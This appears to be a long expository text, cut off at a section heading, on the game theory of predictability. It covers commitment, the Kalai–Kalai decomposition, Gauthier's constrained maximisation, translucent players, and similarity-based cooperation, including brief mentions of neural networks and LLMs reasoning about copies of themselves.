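In Matching Pennies the cost of being predicted has a simple formula. Let *q* now be the share of rounds in which an opponent predicts the coin correctly. The opponent wins 1 in those rounds and loses 1 in the rest, so it earns

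*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

per round. At 60% accuracy it earns 0.2 per round, and at 100% it earns 1. An opponent that is right less than half the time can do the opposite of what its forecasts suggest, so the agent is safe only when *q* is exactly one half. Showing heads half the time isn't enough to ensure this. If the agent also switches faces after 60% of rounds, an opponent that always expects a switch will be right 60% of the time.

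*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a general result for zero-sum games in which one agent can learn the other's move before choosing its own, possibly by giving up some payoff. In every equilibrium of the new game, the predictor does at least as well as in the original game, and the other agent does no better. In the paper's example, one agent picks a whole number from 1 to *N* and the other tries to guess it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. With ten numbers and without prediction, the guesser loses 0.8 per round on average. If it can predict without giving up any payoff, it wins 1 every round.

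### How well people hide their next move

People find it hard to randomise. Gauriot, Page and Wooders report that student subjects in the laboratory don't choose in the equilibrium proportions, and that their choices depend on their earlier ones. Those students had little practice and perhaps little reason to care. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) studied professional tennis players, who have a lot of practice and strong reasons to care.

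They couldn't observe what the receiver expected, so they couldn't work out the correct proportions. Instead, they relied on another property of a mixed-strategy equilibrium, which is that serves in both directions should win equally often. A server who won more often by serving left should serve left more, and the receiver should then cover that side, until the win rates were equal. They used videotapes of ten important men's matches to record the direction of each first serve and who won the point. They treated each combination of server and side of the court as a separate game, which gave 40 games.

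A statistical test rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in only one of the 40 games, and chance alone would produce about two rejections. In that one game, from the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras won 61% of points when he served left from one side of the court and 85% when he served right. The players did worse at making each serve independent of the last, because they switched direction too often. The same tests found far larger departures from randomness in laboratory data.

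The equal win rates are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the 40 games contained fewer than 90 serves, so only a large difference could have been statistically significant. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the two win rates differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the games. It also reports that Gauriot and colleagues later tested about half a million serves and still couldn't reject equal win rates for the best male players.

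*Minimax Under Pressure* examines ten of the best male servers of 2010 to 2015, divides their serves into three directions instead of two, and separates pressure points, such as those on which the server could lose the game, from ordinary ones. Win rates were no longer equal, and the players used their favourite serves more on pressure points. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all the points.

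John McEnroe had a similar habit in the 1980 Wimbledon final. From one side of the court, he served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time at 30–40, when Borg needed one more point to win the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving to cover his backhand before McEnroe had served. The study credits Borg's eventual victory to returns he hit after anticipating the serve this way.

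The study acknowledges that saving a good serve may be sensible, because receivers learn to return a serve they see often. If so, the players may be optimising over a whole match rather than point by point. Either way, a receiver who knows the score can predict their serves better than one who knows only how often they use each serve overall.

### Binding oneself

In a variable-sum game, an agent may want the other agent to be able to predict what it will do. Schelling argued that the power to constrain someone else often depends on the power to bind oneself. Once an agent has visibly given up its alternatives, it is up to the other agent to adapt.

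*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) recounts an earlier formal argument of this kind by the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm gains if it can commit to a level of production before its rival chooses. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 12 minus the total the two firms produce. If both choose at the same time, in equilibrium each makes 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead commits to making 6 and its rival can see this, the rival's best response is to make 3. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

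The leader gains only because it can't change its production after the follower chooses. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would prefer to cut its own production to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower that expected this would not have settled on 3. The follower loses by knowing what the leader will do, since it would have earned 16 if both had chosen without seeing the other's choice.

An agent can also commit to a mixed strategy. The other agent then sees the probabilities before choosing, but not the move drawn. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the agent that commits, called the leader, gets a payoff at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. This is mainly because the leader can always commit to its own half of an equilibrium, and the follower's half is still a best response. The follower may have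 other best responses that are worse for the leader, but the leader can usually remove them by adjusting its probabilities slightly. Committing to a single move has no such guarantee. In Matching Pennies, a leader who does so loses 1, while one who commits to a fair coin toss gets 0 on average, the same as in equilibrium.

In the Trust Game, the trustee can gain more from a mixed commitment than from a full one. Without commitment both agents get 0, and if the trustee commits to always honouring trust both get 20. But the truster will deal whenever the chance of honour is above 83%. Suppose the trustee commits to honouring trust with probability 84%. The truster still deals, and its expected payoff is 0.84 × 20 − 0.16 × 100 = 0.8. The trustee's is 0.84 × 20 + 0.16 × 100 = 32.8. The commitment makes the trustee just trustworthy enough to deal with, and nearly all the gain goes to the trustee.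 If the truster could foresee the actual choice each time, it would walk out before any betrayal. The trustee would then do best to honour trust every time, and both would get 20.

Partial commitment doesn't always help the agent who makes it. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions and stays free to choose within the set she commits to. If the sets divide her options into separate intervals, such as low, medium and high production, her payoff lies between what she would get with full commitment and with none. With other collections of sets, she may do worse than in any equilibrium without commitment.

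### When the predictor loses

The firm that sees its rival's production before choosing its own has better information but earns less. Kovařík and colleagues reduce this effect to a four-outcome game they call the Commitment Game, in which Row is the agent that may be able to predict the other.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row: down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

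Suppose first that Row can't predict. Column prefers left whatever Row does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if Row plays up and 1 instead of 0 if Row plays down. Row knows this and plays down, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1.

Now suppose that Row always predicts Column's move and plays a best response to it. If Column plays left, Row plays down and Column gets 1. If Column plays right, Row plays up and Column gets 2. Column therefore plays right. Row's payoff has fallen from 2 to 1, and Column's has risen from 1 to 2, even though Row's forecast is perfect and requires no resources.

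If looking is free but optional, Row can decline to look, and the original outcome is still an equilibrium. But it is fragile, because Row loses nothing by looking if Column plays left and gains something if Column plays right by mistake. If Column believes that Row looks with probability *s* and otherwise plays down, it expects 1 from left and 2*s* from right, so it switches to right when *s* is above one half. To protect itself, Row would have to convince Column that it isn't looking, which is itself a commitment.

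If Column's move is fixed, a correct forecast can never hurt Row, since Row could ignore it. Row loses because Column chooses differently when it expects Row to predict that choice. The same effect can help both agents. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter can see what the other will do, the other gets 4 by hunting stag, because its partner will follow, and only 3 by hunting hare.

Prediction can also ruin a partnership. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one person proposes a startup to another. If they go ahead, each gains 100, and the second puts their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess leads to jail. So the first leaves the account alone, and the second accepts the proposal. If the first could predict the password with little effort,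 the theft would succeed. The second would foresee that and turn down the startup, and neither would gain the 100. The second person therefore wants the first to be able to predict how they will behave as a colleague, but not which password they will choose.

### Agents known for the wrong thing

An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is completely predictable. In a single round, this doesn't hurt the agent, because the partner would defect anyway. It hurts when the partner might otherwise have had a reason not to defect. If the two play ten rounds and the partner knows that the agent will always cooperate, the partner gets 50 by defecting throughout and only 30 by cooperating. Damer and Gini therefore require their agents to stop cooperating with an opponent that has a history of not cooperating, so that others can predict the agents' behavior but can't count on unconditional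 cooperation.

In Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row: swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row: straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If everyone knows that Row always swerves, Column goes straight and Row gets 1. If everyone knows that Row always goes straight, Column swerves and Row gets 4. Row is equally predictable in both cases. In another equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. Each then gets 2 on average, and they crash in a quarter of their meetings.

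Suppose now that Column can predict Row and always does. Row knows this, so it goes straight and Column has to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues note that whether this leaves Column worse off depends on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have reached. Column loses 3 if Row would have been the one to swerve, 1 if both would have randomised, and nothing if Column would have swerved anyway.

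Being predictable can also hurt or help in bargaining. Suppose a seller would part with a bicycle for anything over $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. If the buyer can predict the seller's lowest price, it offers $61. But if the seller has visibly bound itself to refuse anything under $95, perhaps by giving the sale to an agent with strict instructions, a buyer who predicts the refusal pays $95. If the buyer has also bound itself to pay no more than $65, there is no sale.

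Demski points to an early analysis of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties first commit to threats and then make demands. If both expect a deal that leaves no gains unclaimed, their threats affect only how they divide the gains. Choosing threats is then as adversarial as a fixed-sum game, even though the bargain as a whole benefits both.

### Separating common interest from competition

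All these games mix a reason to be predictable with a reason not to be. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to separate the two. Let *A* be Row's payoff at some outcome and *B* be Column's. Then

*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2

*B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2.

The common-interest part, (*A* + *B*)/2, is the same for both agents. The competitive part, (*A* − *B*)/2, is what Row gains and Column loses relative to an equal division. Splitting the payoffs this way for every outcome turns any two-agent game into the sum of a game of pure common interest and a zero-sum game.

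| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | | | |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Trust Game** | | | |
| Truster walks out | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Truster trusts, trustee honours | 20, 20 | 20 | 0, 0 |
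| Truster trusts, trustee betrays | −100, 100 | 0 | −100, +100 |

In the common-interest part of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is dominant. It adds 0.5 if the partner cooperates and 1.5 if the partner defects. In the competitive part, defecting is dominant and adds 2.5 whatever the partner does. Defecting is dominant in the full game because this 2.5 is larger than either gain from cooperating.

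The decomposition also shows when being predicted helps an agent. Suppose the agent's choice is fixed, and its partner predicts it and switches to a better reply. Let *c* be the resulting change in the common-interest part and *k* the change in the competitive part, counted in the predicted agent's favour. The predicted agent gains *c* + *k* and the predictor gains *c* − *k*, which must be positive for the predictor to switch. If *c* is zero or negative, *k* must then be negative, so the predicted agent loses. If *c* is positive, the predicted agent also gains, unless the competitive part moves against it by *c* or more.

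In a zero-sum game *c* is always zero, so the predicted agent loses whatever the predictor gains. When a truster predicts honour and deals instead of leaving, *c* is 20 and *k* is 0. The truster can't use its knowledge against an honest trustee, because *k* is 0 whether it deals or leaves. When a partner predicts cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and switches from cooperating to defecting, *c* is −0.5 and *k* is −2.5, so the cooperator loses 3 and the partner gains 2. In Chicken, if a driver is known to swerve and the other driver switches to going straight, *c* is −0.5 and *k* is −1.5 for the predictable driver. If the driver is known to go straight and the other switches to swerving, *c* is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5.

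In the Commitment Game, both agents change their moves, but the decomposition still explains the result. The common-interest part is 1.5 at every outcome except the one where both get 0. The agents avoid that outcome with or without prediction, so prediction doesn't increase the common-interest part. It only changes the competitive part, by 1 in Column's favor.

Kalai and Kalai use the decomposition to calculate what two agents should get if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Each agent gets the highest common-interest payoff plus its minimax value in the competitive part. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor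 goes to the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The highest common-interest payoff is half of that total, or $340 each. The competitive part is worth $100 to the first vendor and costs the second the same amount, so they should end up with $440 and $240. To reach that split, the first vendor pays the second $160 to commit to the airport.

The same calculation gives 3 to each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 20 in the Trust Game. The agents would get these payoffs if each could count on the other to cooperate or honour trust.

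The calculation assumes transferable payoffs, which means they are in money or measured in money, so that a dollar paid by one agent lowers its payoff by exactly as much as it raises the other's. It also assumes that the agents care only about their average payoff and not about risk. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that these conditions, and the need for binding agreements, limit where their solution applies.

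The decomposition needs a common unit, so Demski's objection to adding up payoffs applies here too. If we double Column's payoffs in Matching Pennies, a match gives 1 and −2 and a mismatch gives −1 and 2. The common-interest part is now −0.5 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch, as if both agents wanted the coins to differ, although neither agent's preferences have changed. When payoffs aren't in money, the sizes of *c* and *k* therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether each agent gains or loses from the prediction, because that depends only on the agent's own payoffs before and after.

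## Why the rule an agent follows must be predictable, not only its act

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting Row's act gives Column no reason to cooperate, because Column does better by defecting whatever Row does. Predicting Row's rule can give Column a reason. Suppose Row's rule is to cooperate if it predicts that Column will cooperate, and otherwise to defect. Suppose also that Row always predicts Column correctly, and that Column knows all this. Column can no longer get 5 by defecting while Row cooperates, because Row would foresee the defection and defect too. Cooperating now gets Column 3 and defecting gets it 1, so Column cooperates even if it cares only about its own payoff.

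This is conditional cooperation, which requires Row to predict Column's act and Column to know Row's rule. If both agents follow that rule, each agent's prediction also depends on the other's, so they need some way to resolve this circularity.

### Gauthier's argument

The best-known case for adopting such a rule is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier started with agents who may care about nothing but their own goals, and tried to show that they still have reason to keep agreements that benefit everyone involved. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that gives it the most, so it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser plays her part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair and she expects to do better by it than if everyone maximised straightforwardly. If she expects her partner to defect, she defects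 too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two agents who both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma do better than two who both defect.
2. Agents are translucent, meaning that others can often tell which disposition an agent has, though not always.
3. Constrained maximisers cooperate with agents they take to be constrained maximisers, and with nobody else.
4. So a constrained maximiser gets chances to cooperate that a straightforward maximiser mostly misses. If agents recognise each other well enough, and enough of them are constrained maximisers, she has the higher expected payoff.
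5. It is rational to have the disposition with the highest expected payoff.
6. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when a different act would pay more at the time.
7. So it is rational to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner one takes to be a constrained maximiser.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* presents Gauthier as arguing first for acquiring the disposition and then for acting on it. The case for acquiring it is mostly arithmetic if we grant that agents are translucent. Step 6 is a claim about what rational choice is, and many philosophers reject it.

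### How good the recognition has to be

Gauthier used payoffs of 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population that meets at random. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser mistakes him for a constrained one and is exploited. In all other meetings both agents defect and get 1/3.

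A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when she and another recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser takes her in. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he takes in a constrained one, so his expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Hers is higher when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

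If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if their chance of recognising each other is more than three times their chance of being exploited when they meet a straightforward maximiser. If they recognise each other 90% of the time, they must therefore misjudge straightforward maximisers less than 30% of the time.

With *T* for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector, the general condition is

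*p*/*q* > (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + (1 − *r*)(*P* − *S*)/[*r*(*R* − *P*)].

| Share of constrained maximisers | Required *p*/*q*, Gauthier's payoffs | Required *p*/*q*, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 101 | 51.5 |

In both games the required ratio stays above 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, because exploiting someone improves on the mutual defection payoff by twice as much as cooperating does. When constrained maximisers are rare, they need almost perfect recognition to come out ahead.

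*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds to Gauthier's model a kind of mistake that the formula leaves out. A constrained maximiser may recognise another who fails to recognise her, and the other then exploits her by accident. With Gauthier's payoffs, the two get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each would get if neither cooperated. Let *g* be the chance that a constrained maximiser correctly recognises another, and *h* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools her. Once we count the accidents, the condition becomes *g*/*h* > 1 + 1/*r*. This is easier to meet, because *g* requires only one of the two agents to judge correctly.

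Franssen's more serious complaint is that the argument arguably applies only to a single chooser who enters a population of simple rule-followers. For that newcomer, *r* is fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices, which depend on what they expect of each other. When *p*/*q* is 5, for example, constrained maximisation is the better choice only if more than a quarter of the population adopts it. The choice between dispositions is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which neither a population of constrained maximisers nor a population of straightforward maximisers has a reason to change.

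The recognition rates may also change, since a straightforward maximiser gains by passing for a constrained one. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between reading others and manipulating them. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that natural selection favours more scrutiny when cheats do more damage. By the same reasoning, it should favour more manipulation when cheating brings larger gains. The two capacities could end up evenly matched, or one could outpace the other.

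### Whether a rational disposition makes the act rational

Even if recognition is good enough and constrained maximisers do better, it may still be irrational to cooperate when the moment comes. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard example. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver nearby will take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he thinks will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay once he is home. The other driver sees this and leaves him there.

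Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 to him and the reward would cost him 100. A man disposed to pay ends up with 900, and a man disposed not to pay ends up with 0, so the disposition to pay is better. But once he is home, he gets 1,000 by refusing and 900 by paying, and refusing can't put him back in the desert. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and if he is right, step 6 fails.

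Threats make step 6 look worse. Suppose someone profits because others know that he will blow up himself and anyone who refuses his demands. If it is always rational to act on a rational disposition, then when somebody does refuse, he should blow them both up.

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier answered with a narrower principle. An agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test, because 900 is better than 0, and so does a constrained maximiser who cooperates and gets 3 instead of 1. The bomber fails it, which deals with the threats. But the hitchhiker must still compare paying with a fate he has already escaped, and someone who thinks only the options still open matter has no reason to accept that comparison.

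Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer with the later crop won't help today because he expects no help in return tomorrow, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the question of why, when two agents can see each other's intentions, either should expect the other to carry out an intention that it would gain by ignoring.

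The economist Ken Binmore rejected an earlier step in the argument. Defecting is dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so rational players defect, and he thought it was a mistake to look for a way around this. If players can fix their dispositions in advance and read each other's, they are playing a different game. Binmore also doubted that people can bind themselves to a disposition, or convince others that they have.

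One reply is to accept that this is a different game and study it. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated agents as computer programs that can read and run each other. A designer chooses the program, and its act follows automatically, so nobody has to decide at the last moment whether to honour an intention, and step 6 isn't needed. Two of his programs cooperate conditionally. The constrained maximiser cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. The reciprocal cooperator also requires that its partner would defect in response to defection. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using the usual values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

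| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against constrained maximiser | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Always defecting is no longer dominant, because it scores 1 against the conditional programs while they score 3 against each other. The reciprocal cooperator scores at least as high as any other program against every opponent. It outscores the constrained maximiser only by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which is hard to reconcile with Gauthier's hope of deriving morality from self-interest. Danielson could build only approximations of the two conditional programs, and some pairs of programs never reach a decision.

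The reply works for agents whose designers can fix a rule and let others inspect it. People usually can't do this, so Binmore's doubts still apply to them unless something else makes their rules readable and binding.

### Players who may give themselves away

People may cooperate because they fear their partner will notice if they decide to defect, which is a simpler reason than Gauthier's. Game theorists normally assume that players are opaque, so one player's change of plan doesn't affect what the others do. Halpern and Pass (2013) drop this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, where players may believe that if they switched strategies, others would switch too.

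Halpern and Pass then ask what rational players could do under "common counterfactual belief of rationality". Under this condition, everyone is rational, each player believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies, everyone believes this of everyone else, and so on. The condition rules out a choice only if the worst result of some alternative is better than the best result of that choice, and the test is repeated on the remaining choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst result of defecting is 1 and the best result of cooperating is 3, so cooperation survives. Defection also survives, so translucent players could rationally cooperate but need not.

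Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, work out when they would. Consider a player who intends to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. She believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she changed her mind, her partner would notice with probability α and defect. Cooperating then brings her β*b* − *c* on average, and defecting brings (1 − α)β*b*. She does better to cooperate if

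αβ*b* > *c*.

Gauthier's payoffs fit this form, with a benefit twice the cost, so αβ must be above 1/2. A player who is 80% confident in her partner must believe that her own change of mind would show more than 62.5% of the time. If the benefit were ten times the cost, that threshold would fall to 12.5%.

This condition doesn't require a contested view of rational choice. The player believes that her decision affects what her partner does, and she picks the act with the best expected consequences. One can question whether this belief is true, because in most experiments the players are anonymous and interact by computer, so a partner can't see any sign of what she has decided. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring the belief with them from everyday life, where their faces and leaked plans do reveal their decisions.

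They apply the same reasoning to three other games. In their Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim a sum between *L* and *H*. Both receive the lower claim, but the person who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other pays an equal penalty. In a Public Goods game, each of *N* players can put a dollar into a pool, and every player receives a fraction ρ of each dollar in it. In Bertrand Competition, *N* firms set prices between *L* and *H*, and the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales.

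| Game | Cooperating means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler's Dilemma | claiming *H* | worthwhile if the bonus is at most (*H* − *L*)β/(1 − αβ), for α of at least 1/2 |
| Public Goods | contributing the whole dollar | worthwhile if αβρ(*N* − 1) > 1 − ρ |
| Bertrand Competition | charging *H* | never worthwhile if β to the power *N* − 1 is below *L*/*H* |

In the Traveller's Dilemma, with claims between $2 and $100 and α and β both at 1/2, a traveller should claim $100 if the bonus is at most about $65. In the Public Goods game, a larger group makes cooperation easier, because more people might notice a defection and withdraw their contributions. If ρ is 0.6, cooperating requires αβ to exceed 2/3 with two players but only 1/6 with five. In Bertrand Competition, a larger group makes cooperation harder, because a single firm charging less takes the sales from all the others. If the lowest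 allowed price is half the highest and each rival cooperates with probability 0.8, charging the high price can't be worthwhile with five or more firms.

Earlier experiments had found both effects of group size. They had also found that people cooperate more when the benefit in a Prisoner's Dilemma is larger, and less when the bonus in the Traveler's Dilemma or the price floor in Bertrand Competition is higher. To predict these patterns, Capraro and Halpern have to assume that the population contains players with many different values of α and β. They acknowledge that a model by Charness and Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns, so the patterns can't distinguish translucency from that explanation. They also had no measurement of α, so it was unknown whether real players believe they are readable enough for the condition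 to hold.

A result from Shafir and Tversky fits translucency better than it fits concern for others. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, 63% of people defected when they didn't know their partner's choice, and 90% defected when they did. A partner who has already chosen can't react to signs that a translucent player has changed their mind, so the translucent player should defect.

### Cooperating with similar agents

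The same drop in cooperation would appear if people treated their own choice as evidence of what their partner will choose. The psychologist Ilan Fischer (2009) built a theory of cooperation on perceived similarity of this kind. Suppose that you expect your partner to make the same choice as you with probability *s*, whichever choice you make. Cooperating is then worth *sR* + (1 − *s*)*S* and defecting is worth *sP* + (1 − *s*)*T*, so cooperating is better if

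*s* > (*T* − *S*)/(*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. The same threshold applies if your partner is a conditional cooperator who reads your choice correctly with probability *s*. The reasons for cooperating differ, though, because a partner who reads you responds to your decision, while one who merely resembles you would have made the same choice whatever you decided.

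Philosophers disagree about whether resemblance is a reason to cooperate. Suppose your partner is an exact replica of you, so that you will either both cooperate or both defect. Evidential decision theorists recommend cooperating, because that act would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about. They recommend defecting, because your choice has no effect on the replica's and you get more by defecting whatever the replica does.

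The dispute is the same as in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. By Fischer's formula, someone who treats their choice as evidence of what was predicted should take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders.

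An evidential reasoner also differs from Gauthier's constrained maximiser. If she has already seen her partner cooperate, her own choice gives her no further evidence about her partner's, so she defects. One of Hume's farmers who reasoned this way would accept help today and not return it tomorrow, whereas a constrained maximiser would return it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists by asking what the designers of two agents should do. Each designer submits a policy. Before acting, each agent sees a single, possibly inexact number that measures how different the two policies are. The designers play an ordinary game in which their choices affect what happens, so both sides of the dispute can agree about it.

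In their simplest example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold as her agent's policy. The agent observes the difference between the two thresholds plus a uniformly random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no larger than its own threshold. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers hers to 0.9. The difference is now 0.1, so her agent cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, and it defects 20% of the time. Each defection raises her payoff by 1, which adds 0.2 on average. But the other agent now defects 10% of the time, and each of its defections lowers her payoff by 3, which subtracts 0.3 on average. She loses 0.1 overall, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

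Any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both designers choose it, as is always defecting. The designers therefore still have to coordinate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. For any game, and any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure only has to indicate whether the other designer submitted the expected policy. This permits lopsided outcomes, such as one agent always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time.

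More natural measures rule these out. Suppose the game is symmetric and each agent's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. Suppose also that the measure treats both agents alike, never makes a policy look closer to another than to its own copy, and reveals little when policies are far apart. Then both designers get the same payoff in any equilibrium, provided no other equilibrium is better for one of them and at least as good for the other. If the payoffs were unequal, the designer getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

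Finding such an equilibrium by trial and error is difficult, because a rule of cooperating with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other agent already follows one. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to respond to each other in a more complex version of the game, all 26 pairs ended at or near mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and then trained the pairs together, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but less once they began adapting to each other.

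*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines a type of equilibrium that depends on how similar the players are, to describe how large language models reason about playing against models like themselves. When similarity is 0, these equilibria are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria. Full cooperation is the only equilibrium once similarity passes 1/2 in some of the games studied, and 2/3 in others. Complete similarity would require the same underlying model, the same instructions and the same surrounding software. The theory can accurately describe how agents reason whether or not they should reason that way. But anyone who recommends this reasoning to an agent that has no influence on its partner has to side with evidential decision theory.

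### How well people recognise cooperators

Gauthier's argument depends on people recognising each other's dispositions. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) tested how well strangers do this. Participants talked in small groups, knowing that they would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Each person chose privately and predicted what the others would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from picking people at random.

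The participants' predictions were right about 76% of the time, only slightly better than the 74% they would have scored by predicting cooperation every time. Their figures imply that they expected cooperation from about 89% of cooperators, but also from about 60% of defectors. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximisers who acted on these predictions, *g*/*h* is about 1.5. With Gauthier's payoffs and 74% constrained maximisers, it would have to be above 2.35 for them to do better than the defectors. At this level of accuracy, constrained maximisers do better only if the benefit of cooperation is nearly four times its cost.

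Later results suggest that accuracy depends on whether people know about the game while they talk. When experimenters repeated the design and announced the game in advance, people again predicted better than chance. But when other experimenters told strangers about the game only after a casual conversation, the strangers couldn't predict each other's choices. Only people who watched the conversations on video, without knowing that a game had followed, came close to beating chance, and they did so reliably only for people of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face, which researchers had proposed as signs of a defector, predicted neither who defected nor whom observers suspected. People who know that a game is coming can discuss it and make promises, so the announced games may measure how well strangers judge promises more than how well they judge character.

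People also think they are easier to read than they are. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how often others would catch them. This mistake is enough for Capraro and Halpern's condition because α is a player's belief about herself, and a player who wrongly thinks her guilt will show still has a reason to cooperate. Gauthier's condition uses the actual rates of recognition, *p* and *q*. If a population cooperated only because its members overestimated their own transparency, anyone who noticed that defectors usually go undetected would do better than them by defecting.

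## How two agents can predict each other without endless regress

Suppose that Row and Column each cooperate only if they predict that the other will. To predict Column, Row has to work out what Column predicts about Row, which depends on what Row predicts about Column, and so on. If the agents are computer programs and each begins by running the other, neither ever chooses, because every run starts another.

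Even if the chain of predictions ended, the agents could both cooperate or both defect. Their rules require only that their acts match, so in either case both agents have predicted correctly and followed their rules. A solution therefore has to end the chain in mutual cooperation.

Most known solutions are for programs that can read each other's code, as Danielson's could. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this as a game between two designers, Alice and Bob, who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004.

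### Recognising an exact copy

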